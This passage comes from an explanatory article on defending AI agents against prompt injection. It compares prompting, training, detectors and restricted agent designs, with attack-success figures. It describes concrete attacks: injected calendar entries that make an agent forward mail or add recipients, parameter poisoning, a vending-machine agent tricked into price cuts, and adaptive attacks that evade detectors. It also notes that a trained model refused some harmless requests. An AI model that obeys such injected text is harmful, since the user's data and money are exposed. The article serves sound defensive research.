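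Neither figure accounts for the size of the harm. An email wrongly marked as read and a backdoor in a company's software each count as one success. This matters most when the measured rate is very low. Commenting in June 2026 on 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts, Willison (2026) accepted that the leading labs' training seems to have made such attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying a system where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

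## Prompting and training models to disregard injected instructions

The training that Willison credits changes a model's weights, so a developer who builds on another company's model usually can't retrain it this way but can still change the prompt. For example, the calendar assistant's software could mark the stranger's entry as untrusted before the model reads it, or repeat the user's request after the entry.

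### Marking untrusted text and repeating the request

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Microsoft researchers, proposes marking untrusted text. In the simplest form of spotlighting, the software puts a marker before and after the text, and the developer tells the model to obey nothing between the markers. This can fail if an attacker guesses the closing marker and includes it in the text. In a stronger form, called datamarking, the software puts an unusual character between all the words, as in "Budget^meeting^at^ten", so there is no closing marker to forge. The software can also encode the text, for example in Base64, so that it no longer looks like an instruction, but only the more capable models decode it reliably.

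Hines and colleagues reported that Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT models from more than 50% to less than 2%, with little effect on their performance on ordinary tasks.

A simpler defence, called repetition or sandwiching, adds the user's request again after each tool result, so the last thing the model reads before it acts is the request to send the boss today's schedule. In Debenedetti and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, repetition lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 58% to 28%, while markers around the tool results lowered it to 42%. With repetition the agent also completed 86% of its ordinary tasks instead of 69%, presumably because the reminder kept it working on the user's request.

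Marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request add tokens to the model's input but don't train the model to ignore injected instructions. An attacker can search for text that the model follows despite these additions. In tests with fixed attacks, the success rate against these methods was as low as 1%. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, it rose above 95% for both.

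Repeating the user's request helps only if the injected instruction conflicts with it, and the one in ShadowLeak didn't appear to. Spotlighting gave GPT-4o no protection against parameter poisoning.

### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes how to train a model to rank its instructions. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then any in a tool's output. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits with the higher ones and ignore one that conflicts with them.

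The researchers trained the model on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and put the pieces at different ranks. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For simplicity, they treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

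After training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 63% better at resisting attempts to extract the developer's instructions. It was also over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, which the researchers had left out of the training, so its resistance extended beyond the kinds of attacks it had been trained on. However, it also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

The model learns to give some text less authority. This works only when it correctly recognises whose text it is reading, and probes by Ye and colleagues suggest that models judge this largely by how the text sounds. A coding agent also cannot treat every instruction in a tool result as hostile, because it has to follow legitimate AGENTS.md files.

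### Separate fields and paired answers

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), short for "structured queries", comes closer to the separate fields that Willison wanted in 2022. The application supplies its instruction and its data separately, and ordinary software joins them using reserved tokens. The software also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary between the fields.

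The software can enforce that boundary, but it can't make the model ignore instructions in the data. The researchers therefore trained models on examples in which some data fields contained an extra instruction and the correct answer ignored it. The models learned to follow only the instruction field. Handwritten attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time. On a Llama model, training reduced the success rate of a gradient attack called GCG from 97%, but only to 58%.

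StruQ's training shows the model only the right answer. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) adds the wrong one. Each training example has an input x, which contains a legitimate request and some data with an injected instruction. It also has two responses: y₊ answers the request, and y₋ obeys the injection. Training makes y₊ more likely and y₋ less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. In symbols, it minimises

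L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives response y to input x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the frozen copy. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change in the probabilities counts.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and L is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the right answer ten times as likely and the wrong one a thousandth as likely, the expression in square brackets becomes log 10,000, or about 9.2, and L falls to about 0.34.

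The formula also shows why training gives the model only a tendency to ignore injected instructions. L keeps falling as the wrong answer becomes less likely, but that answer's probability never reaches zero. More importantly, training lowers the average of L over the training set, and an attacker can write an input unlike any in that set, so even a thousandfold reduction on the training examples doesn't guarantee any reduction on the stranger's next calendar entry.

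Meta later applied the method to Llama 3.3 70B. *Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) used general instruction-following data for training, and the resistance carried over to agents that call tools. Static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded about 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues raised this to 96% with adaptive attacks. Their search attack had succeeded in every case against Llama 3.3 70B without this training, so the training appears to have made very little difference under adaptive attack. The comparison is rough because they chose an attack method separately for each defence.

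### Training against an automated attacker

If training on a fixed set of attacks leaves a model open to new ones, an obvious remedy is to keep generating new attacks during training. OpenAI announced a system for this in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. GPT-Red writes injections while other models learn to resist them, and as these defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. The defenders must also keep completing legitimate tasks, since otherwise they could succeed at resisting injections by refusing everything.

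If S(θ, φ) is the success rate of an attacker with weights φ against a defender with weights θ, the ideal version of this training solves

min over θ of ( max over φ of S(θ, φ) )

The defender would then resist even the best possible attacker. In practice, the training covers only the attacks that GPT-Red finds, so the defender learns to resist GPT-Red and perhaps similar attackers.

GPT-Red seems good at finding attacks. It succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), which doesn't say how many tries either side had. In one test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered another item worth over $100 for $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack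 its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI has kept the system in-house because it works too well to release.

OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, whose largest version is Sol, and in August published results for GPT-Red's attacks on the finished models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77%. OpenAI continued the same kind of training on a larger scale for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, based on the resistance rates in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

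That is an eighteenfold improvement against OpenAI's own kind of attacker. On a benchmark of attacks collected by Gray Swan, the attack success rate with 15 tries fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two measures count tries differently, which may explain some of the gap, but a model trained against GPT-Red can also be expected to do best against it. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that had produced no training data, but it reports no such split for prompt injection.

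Results for Luna, a smaller version of GPT-5.6, give another reason for caution. Luna did slightly better than Sol against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, with a rate of 2.94% (lower is better), but much worse on Gray Swan's benchmark in July, with 43.9% to Sol's 20.0%.

### How far frontier models have come

Gray Swan's benchmark reuses attacks from public contests such as the one that Dziemian and colleagues describe. It keeps the attacks that worked on several models and measures the chance that at least one of up to 15 attempts succeeds in a scenario. Anthropic reported the lowest rate in its system card of 1 September 2026, 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra two days later. These figures don't cover newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

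| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 tries, July benchmark | Attacker succeeds within 15 tries, September benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | |

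The July column comes from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which reports that attacks succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. A single try against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 tries against Opus 5. Anthropic ran this comparison and had an interest in the result. It also tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested its rivals through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would favour the rivals, so they can't explain Anthropic's lead.

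By September, Anthropic had begun requiring outside testers to leave on the filters that block dangerous requests about cyberattacks and biology. When the cyber filter is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. Anthropic left out its safeguards built specifically against prompt injection. OpenAI tested what it calls a safeguards-enabled checkpoint of Astra, and used 1,810 attacks to Anthropic's 1,804. The two companies' figures therefore come from nearly the same benchmark but not from one controlled experiment.

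Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had higher attack rates in September than in July. In that time, Anthropic's version of the benchmark had gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios, for a total of 37. The filters may account for some of the change in Opus 5, but the new attacks are a likely cause for both models. A score on this benchmark therefore goes out of date even if the model stays the same. Anthropic also warns that models do worse on attacks collected in contests that targeted them, and it leaves such models out of its September comparison.

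Comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable, because the attacks and conditions are more alike. Opus 5's rate was less than half of Opus 4.8's, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's. Comparisons with 2025 are less reliable because the tests differed. In November 2025, The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but on an older Gray Swan benchmark that allowed up to 100 tries.

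Most of the attacks that still succeeded against Fable 5.1 were on agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the success rate was 4.1%. The rate was 0.3% for coding agents and zero for agents that use other tools. The calendar assistant is in this last group, so one of these collected attacks would probably fail if the stranger sent it.

### The same models against an attacker that learns

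Anthropic also tested its models with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. In the coding tests, Shade had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade on those scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The results below are for models that reason before acting and have no safeguards specific to prompt injection.

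| Model | Original attacker: successful tries | Original attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful tries | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

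Opus 5 looked like one of the safer models against the original attacker but was the easiest to fool when the attacker was stronger. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against it had succeeded 0.4% of the time. The tasks differ, but Nasr and colleagues had found the same pattern with published defences a year earlier.

In the stronger test, the older Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. This is the best evidence so far that training can protect a model against a strong automated attacker. However, the cyber filter determined which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Shade may also have had little or no training against Fable 5.1, since Gray Swan trained at least the original version of Shade on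 earlier models. Users get the combined system rather than Fable 5.1 alone, and the attacker succeeded against it in 38 of 40 scenarios.

The fallback also made Opus 5 appear more vulnerable. In July, before Anthropic included Opus 4.8 in this test, the original attacker succeeded in 0.56% of tries on Opus 5. By September the figure was 2.68%, with Opus 4.8 answering 57% of the requests. Anthropic corrected another error at the same time. Gray Swan had labelled some runs of Anthropic's newer models "without thinking" when the models had been reasoning. With the correct settings, the stronger attacker succeeded in 40.30% of tries on Sonnet 5 without reasoning, and less often with it. On Opus 5 it succeeded in 84.94% of tries without reasoning, and reasoning didn't lower the rate.

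The results for other kinds of agent are much better. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 tries. In a browser test, Anthropic made ten tries in each of 110 environments with attacks written against Claude Opus 4.7, and 2.64% of tries worked on Fable 5.1. Coding was the weak area in the adaptive tests, though it was one of the strong ones on the benchmark. Some of this is due to the fallback, which happens mostly in coding.

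Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually can't practise on the victim's exact task, and 200 failed attempts might attract attention. This is a fair point about the stranger with the calendar entry, but it applies less well to coding agents, because an attacker can often install the same agent, copy a public repository and practise in private.

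### Six thousand failed attempts

The challenge that Willison commented on in June gives a different kind of evidence, because people attacked a live target and wanted to win. If the 6,000 failed attempts had been independent and equally good, we could be 95% confident that the success rate was below 0.05%. They were probably neither, since contestants copy one another and many try familiar tricks.

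The contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran gives some idea of how much we can learn from a challenge in which the attacks fail. Participants made an average of about 500 attempts on each model in each scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 held out in 24 of the main scenarios but failed in the other 13, so a test using only one of those 24 would have made it look secure. The June challenge drew far more attempts than that average, so it is stronger evidence about its own target, but it doesn't show how the same model would do with different tools and a different task.

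Willison seems right about both the improvement and the remaining risk. Thousands of attempts can now fail where one blunt command would once have succeeded, and the benchmark scores are consistent with this. The Shade results, published three months later, support his warning about more sophisticated attackers.

His advice about irreversible damage follows from the fact that training makes a successful injection less likely but does not reduce the loss when one succeeds. If the assistant adds a false meeting to the calendar, the user can delete it, and a developer might reasonably accept that happening once in several thousand attacks. If it sends the company's money to a stranger or deletes the only copy of a file, having blocked thousands of earlier attacks does not undo the loss.

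## Detectors that screen content and actions

A developer who doesn't want to rely on training alone can add a detector, a separate check that looks for attacks while the agent runs. The calendar assistant's software could inspect the stranger's entry before the model reads it, or inspect the call to `email.write` before sending anything. Detectors differ mainly in what information is available at the time of the check.

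| Detector | What it examines | When it can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The words of a tool result | Before the agent's model reads them |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activity as it reads | Before the model acts on the text |
| Parser | A tool result, compared with the data the task needs | Before the agent's model reads it |
| Task check | Instructions and tool calls, compared with the user's request | When an instruction arrives, or before a tool call runs |
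| Causal test | A proposed tool call, compared with what the agent does when outside text has less influence | Before the tool call runs |

### Classifying the words

Suppose the developer installs a detector from the security company Protect AI. The detector is a small language model trained on harmless text and known injections. When `calendar.read` returns the day's entries, the software passes them to the detector before adding them to the agent's sequence. The detector scores how closely the text resembles an injection, and the software compares the score with a threshold.

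If the stranger's entry openly orders the assistant to disregard its instructions, the score will probably be high and the software will withhold the result. This blocks the attack, but it also keeps the boss from getting the budget meeting and the dentist's appointment, which were in the same result. If the entry reads like ordinary office administration, the score will probably be low and the model will receive the text unchanged. One attack that beat this classifier presented the deletion of a file as routine record-keeping for a rescheduled meeting.

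Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attacker had the advantage of seeing the detector's score after every attempt, but anyone can download Protect AI's model and practise on it. Human contestants also produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting.

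Nasr and colleagues explain that many successful attack texts contain nothing obviously harmful, so a detector couldn't flag them out of context without also flagging a lot of legitimate text. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. They still consider detectors useful because these are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Most injections that researchers have counted on the public web are of this kind.

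### What false alarms cost

Few of the messages an assistant reads are attacks, so a detector's false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones even if it rarely flags a harmless message. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of a million messages, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms. More than 99% of its alarms are false, so a user who is asked to review every one will probably learn to click through them.

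In general, if a share b of messages are attacks, and the detector catches a share c of attacks and flags a share f of honest messages, the number of false alarms per attack caught is

f(1 − b) / (cb)

To produce only one false alarm per attack caught in the example, the detector could flag only about one honest message in 10,500 while still catching 95% of attacks. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. If a higher threshold lowered the false alarm rate f to 0.1% and the catch rate c to 80%, there would be 12.5 false alarms per attack caught, but the detector would miss 20 attacks in every 100 instead of five. An attacker who can test the detector will look for text that it misses, so the 95% catch rate may not last.

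False alarms accumulate over a long task. AgentDojo's travel tasks take up to 18 tool calls. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of tool results, it will interrupt about 17% of attack-free tasks of that length (1 − 0.99¹⁸).

Protect AI's detector does much worse than this. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it with three models on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, and it wrongly intervened in 61–65% of them. With GPT-4o, the share of tasks completed fell from 78% to 41%.

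A change to Anthropic's browser safeguards in early 2026 also suggests a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. Anthropic reports that the updated safeguards raised a fifteenth as many false alarms in real use. But in its browser test of 389 scenarios, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in three scenarios with the new safeguards and one with the old. That difference could be chance, but the number of scenarios where attacks succeeded also rose by two for each of the two older models in the test.

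### Reading activity or passing on less

An input classifier evaluates only the attacker's text. An activation probe measures activations inside the agent's own model, so it may detect text that looks harmless but affects the model like a command. Ye and colleagues found a link between role confusion and successful attacks, which gives some reason to expect this.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that InstructDetector, which uses such internal signals to screen content, needs access to the model's internals. Developers usually don't have that access to commercial models, so activation probes are mainly an option for companies that run their own models and people who use open-weight ones. Anthropic calls some of its safeguards "prompt injection probes", but it describes them only as inspecting tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction, which an ordinary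 classifier could also do.

A parser doesn't have to decide whether text is malicious. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, observe that tools often return more data than the agent needs. Like AgentSys, their system has the model specify in advance what data it expects, but the model also specifies any limits on the values. For the calendar, it might expect a start time and a title for each entry. An instruction in the description field should then never reach the agent, though one in the title still could.

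This doesn't work when the agent needs a whole passage, such as an email it has to summarise. Yu and colleagues instead show the passage to a model and see whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, the system can reject the passage or have the model delete the part that caused the call. Together, the two methods kept the average attack success rate below 1% on three open-weight models. However, all the attacks were fixed templates. The model doing the parsing also has to read the attacker's text, so an adaptive attacker could target that model too.

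### Checking actions against the user's task

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) used AgentDojo to test a system that checks whether an instruction helps the user, rather than whether it looks harmful. A model first lists the instructions in the user's messages, which become the goals of the conversation. It then extracts the instructions in each tool result, along with the agent's own plans and tool calls, and scores each from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each goal. If an item's scores add up to zero, the system warns the agent and reminds it of the user's goals. If the item is a tool call, the system also blocks it.

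In the calendar example, the only goal is to send today's schedule to the boss. An instruction to forward the user's unread mail should score zero. An instruction to send the schedule to one more person is closer to the goal, and any score above zero lets it through.

On GPT-4o, the shield cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 47.7% to 2.1%, and the agent completed 70% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 50% without it. Jia and colleagues ran each task once and used only static attacks.

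Some requests tell the agent to take its goal from another document. If a user asks an agent to complete everything on a shared to-do list, anyone who can edit the list can add a task that appears to serve the user. He et al. exclude such cases from their defence because the user has authorised the agent to follow the document's instructions.

### Testing what caused an action

*AttriGuard*, the defence that He and colleagues built, checks a tool call by asking the agent to choose its next step again after weakening the influence of outside text. Suppose the stranger's entry tells the calendar assistant to send a copy of the schedule to a second address:

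1. After reading the calendar, the model proposes two calls to `email.write`, one to the boss and one to the stranger. AttriGuard holds both.
2. A helper model rewrites the calendar. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into reports, so an order to send a copy becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send a copy.
3. The agent's model receives the user's request and its own earlier actions unchanged, together with the rewritten calendar. It chooses its next step again and, if the rewriting has worked, proposes only the email to the boss.
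4. AttriGuard looks for each original call in the second set. A call to a tool that is missing from that set fails, and a call with identical arguments passes. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, the helper model decides whether the call still fits the user's request. It should reject the email to the stranger and approve the one to the boss, even if the summary is worded a little differently.
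5. The software sends the boss's email. The blocked call returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent continues.

The email's text still comes from the original calendar, so clumsy rewriting doesn't spoil the schedule. When He and colleagues had an agent work directly from rewritten text, it completed 62% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71% under the normal design. The extra model calls made tasks take about three times as long as with no defence.

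Another test attacked AttriGuard with an adaptive search, using knowledge of how the defence worked and which calls it had blocked. With up to 200 tries per case, the search succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. The same kind of search succeeded in 52–56% of cases against PIGuard. Against MELON, which reruns the task without the user's real request, it succeeded in 82% on Gemini. Allowing 500 tries raised the success rate against MELON to 90% but left the rate against AttriGuard unchanged.

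All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The agent could treat the visit as a way to find more information for the user, so the attacker's text didn't need to sound like a command. Parameter poisoning can succeed for a similar reason, since a false address for the boss survives the rewriting and both runs may use it. This may explain why AttriGuard reduced such attacks only modestly in tests by Wang, Ma and colleagues.

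AgentSentry, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a more selective test. It removes only the parts of a tool result that contain instructions for the agent, then checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. In one case, a user wanted to schedule a lunch, but a calendar description contained instructions to read the user's unread mail, forward it to the attacker and delete the sent message. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and then creating the event. It still proposed both actions when the injected instruction was removed, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent next proposed reading the unread mail, but it didn't propose this without the instruction, so AgentSentry blocked the action. The agent then finished scheduling the lunch from the cleaned text.

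In 560 attacked office tasks, no attack succeeded, whether AgentSentry stopped after an alarm or continued from cleaned text. But the agent completed 92% of the users' requests when AgentSentry continued, compared with 55% when it stopped.

A related defence, *CausalArmor* (2026), saves work by cleaning outside text only when that text influences a sensitive action more than the user's request does. Zhang and colleagues compared CausalArmor with the other defences on three models and three types of static attack. The ranges below cover the three models.

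| Defence | Ordinary tasks where it wrongly intervened | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26–39% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 61–65% | 10–18% |
| CausalArmor | 45–66% | 12–13% |
| AttriGuard | 21–26% | 2–7% |
| Task Shield | 10–23% | 5–7% |
| AgentSentry | 2–5% | 0% |

AttriGuard and CausalArmor look worse here than in their designers' own tests. AttriGuard's designers, He and colleagues, reported no successful static attacks, and *CausalArmor* reports an attack success rate near zero with almost no loss of utility. The tests used different models and cases, and He and colleagues excluded 62 attack cases they considered outside AttriGuard's purpose. Still, AgentSentry's attack success rate of zero also comes from its own designers, so an independent test may not reproduce it.

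AgentSentry did worse in Zhang and colleagues' harder tests. On longer tasks, where the attack might stay in memory or come in pieces from several sources, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. They also altered attacks to target particular parts of AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two succeeded against AgentSentry, both by presenting a false recipient as an ordinary fact. This test was much smaller than the searches used against AttriGuard.

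### Adding detectors to a resistant model

Most of these experiments use models that are fairly easy to fool by late-2026 standards. Anthropic's system cards give results for stronger models with and without added safeguards. The figures below are for models that reason before acting, and a scenario counts as broken if at least one attack attempt succeeds.

| Model and type of agent | Tries per scenario | Broken without safeguards | Broken with safeguards |
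|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, computer use | 200 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 10 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5, browser | 10 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

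Anthropic found that safeguards cut the success rate of a single attack attempt on Opus 4.6 from 17.8% to 9.7%, but an attacker who kept trying still succeeded in more than half of the scenarios. On Opus 5, safeguards cut the share of successful attempts in the coding test from 0.56% to 0.18%.

The browser results are the most impressive, especially for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which were easy to attack without safeguards. These tests used auto mode, which combines probes that inspect tool results with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both. If each missed 10% of the attacks that fool the model, and their failures were independent, only 1% of those attacks would get past both.

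An attacker can undermine that independence by searching for one text that gets past both checks. This should be harder when one check reads the incoming text and the other judges the resulting action than when several classifiers read the same words. But the attacker had only ten tries per scenario, and even zero successes in 129 similar scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Gray Swan had also developed the coding attacker on earlier models, so the drop from 13 scenarios to four may overstate the protection against someone who practises on Opus 5 with its probes on.

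Safeguards helped agents that operate a computer through its screen much less than they helped browser agents. On Opus 4.8, they lowered the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 7.1% to 5.1%, but the attacker succeeded in one more scenario with safeguards than without them. The computer-use tests of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 used probes without auto mode's classifier for tool calls, so that classifier may account for much of the safeguards' success in the browser.

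## Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Training and detectors lower the chance that an attack works. Other defences assume that the model will sometimes obey instructions in untrusted text, and restrict what can happen when it does. The principle behind these defences, according to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must not be able to use tools that could damage or leak data. Its output must also be safe, because it can include a link that sends private data to an attacker or a summary that passes an injection to another agent.

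These designs can provide a guarantee because ordinary software enforces the restriction. If a program permits only two particular tool calls, it rejects any other call, however persuasive the untrusted text is. Repeated attempts don't help, whereas an attacker facing a detector can keep searching for text that it scores as harmless. The guarantee covers only what the program controls, and it fails if the program has a flaw. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose six patterns for more limited agents.

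| Pattern | What reads the untrusted text | What may pass to the next step | What an attacker can still change | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | No model | The model's choice from a fixed list of actions | The content of the results | Read a result and respond to it |
| Plan then execute | The agent's model, after it has fixed its plan | Text to fill blanks in the planned calls | The contents of those calls | Choose a new action because of what it finds |
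| Map-reduce | A separate model for each document | A restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document | Weigh the full text of several documents together |
| Dual model | A quarantined model without tools | The name of a stored value, or a choice from a fixed set | The stored value or the choice | Plan around the meaning of free text |
| Code then execute | A program and any quarantined models it calls | Values for the program's variables | Those values, and which of the existing branches runs | Take steps that nobody could write in advance |
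| Context minimisation | The model that turns a request into a query | The query and its results | The query | Use details of the request that the query leaves out |

An action selector translates a request into one of the actions its developer has prepared, and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. The calendar assistant could work this way if its developer had prepared an action that copies today's entries into an email to the boss. The stranger's text would still reach the boss, but it couldn't affect the assistant. Because the assistant wouldn't see the entries, it also couldn't shorten the schedule or leave out the dentist appointment.

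Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and a later step sends the files that got a yes. An attacker could get a malicious file sent to the accounts department, but could have done the same with a fake invoice. The malicious file can't affect the answer about any other file. The later step must attach the files without reading them, or the attacker's text will reach a model that can send email.

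Context minimisation mainly addresses attacks in the user's own request, including text pasted from elsewhere. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the request before the model writes its reply. This works only if the query can't carry the customer's instructions. It wouldn't stop the stranger's calendar entry, because that arrives in the query's results.

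### A plan made before reading the calendar

In plan then execute, the model chooses its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. When the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, John Doe, it writes a plan with two calls:

- `calendar.read(today)`
- `email.write(____, "john.doe@example.com")`

The software saves the plan, runs the first call and gives the calendar entries to the model. The model fills in the blank with a summary, and the software sends it to the address in the plan. If the stranger's entry includes a request for a second copy, the model may try to send one, but the software blocks it because the plan contains only one email. The stranger also can't redirect the email by writing that the boss has a new address, because the plan already contains the recipient.

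The stranger can still alter the body of the email. They could leave out the budget meeting, give the wrong time or ask the boss to log in through a link, and the email would come from the user's own account. If the boss also uses an AI assistant, the stranger could include a new injection aimed at that assistant.

Even the recipient is safe only if the address comes from the user or from a source that strangers can't edit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to tell all regular collaborators about a holiday. The assistant has to work out who they are from recent emails and meetings, so the plan can't specify their addresses. Someone who sends enough invitations might end up among the recipients.

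Programmers call the choice and order of actions control flow, and the movement of values between them data flow. Plan then execute protects control flow but leaves data flow open to attack. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compares hijacking control flow to running the attacker's own code. Changing only the data is more like altering one value in a program that otherwise runs as its author intended. Attacks on data flow, which include parameter poisoning, are more limited but can still do serious harm.

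The plan also has to be specific. Piet and colleagues note that some web agents fix a list of goals in advance but let a model choose each click after reading the live page. An injection on that page can still determine what the agent does. Broad tools cause a similar problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose plan allows it only to find and move files, and warn that an injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

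The timing of the restriction also matters. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) uses the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to study when such restrictions prevent leaks. He compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. A leak counts against the design only if the reference agent wouldn't have leaked the same information.

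Dongol proved that there is no such leak if, by the first untrusted read, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes one tool call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their exact timing. If the software withdraws the tools later, an injection can use them first. The calendar assistant can't follow this rule, because it has to send an email after reading the calendar. Dongol also notes that software that refused every call would pass the test, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

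### Using a value without reading it

In the dual-model pattern, the model that chooses actions never reads the calendar. Willison (2023) proposed the pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, carries out the tool calls and passes information between the models.

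For the calendar request, the process could go like this:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to run `calendar.read` for today and store the result as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller stores the entries, including the stranger's. It tells the privileged model only that `$VAR1` is ready.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`, to be stored as `$VAR2`.
4. The controller gives the entries themselves to the quarantined model and stores its summary as `$VAR2`.
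5. The privileged model calls `email.write` with the boss's address and `$VAR2` as the body. The controller replaces that name with the summary and sends the email.

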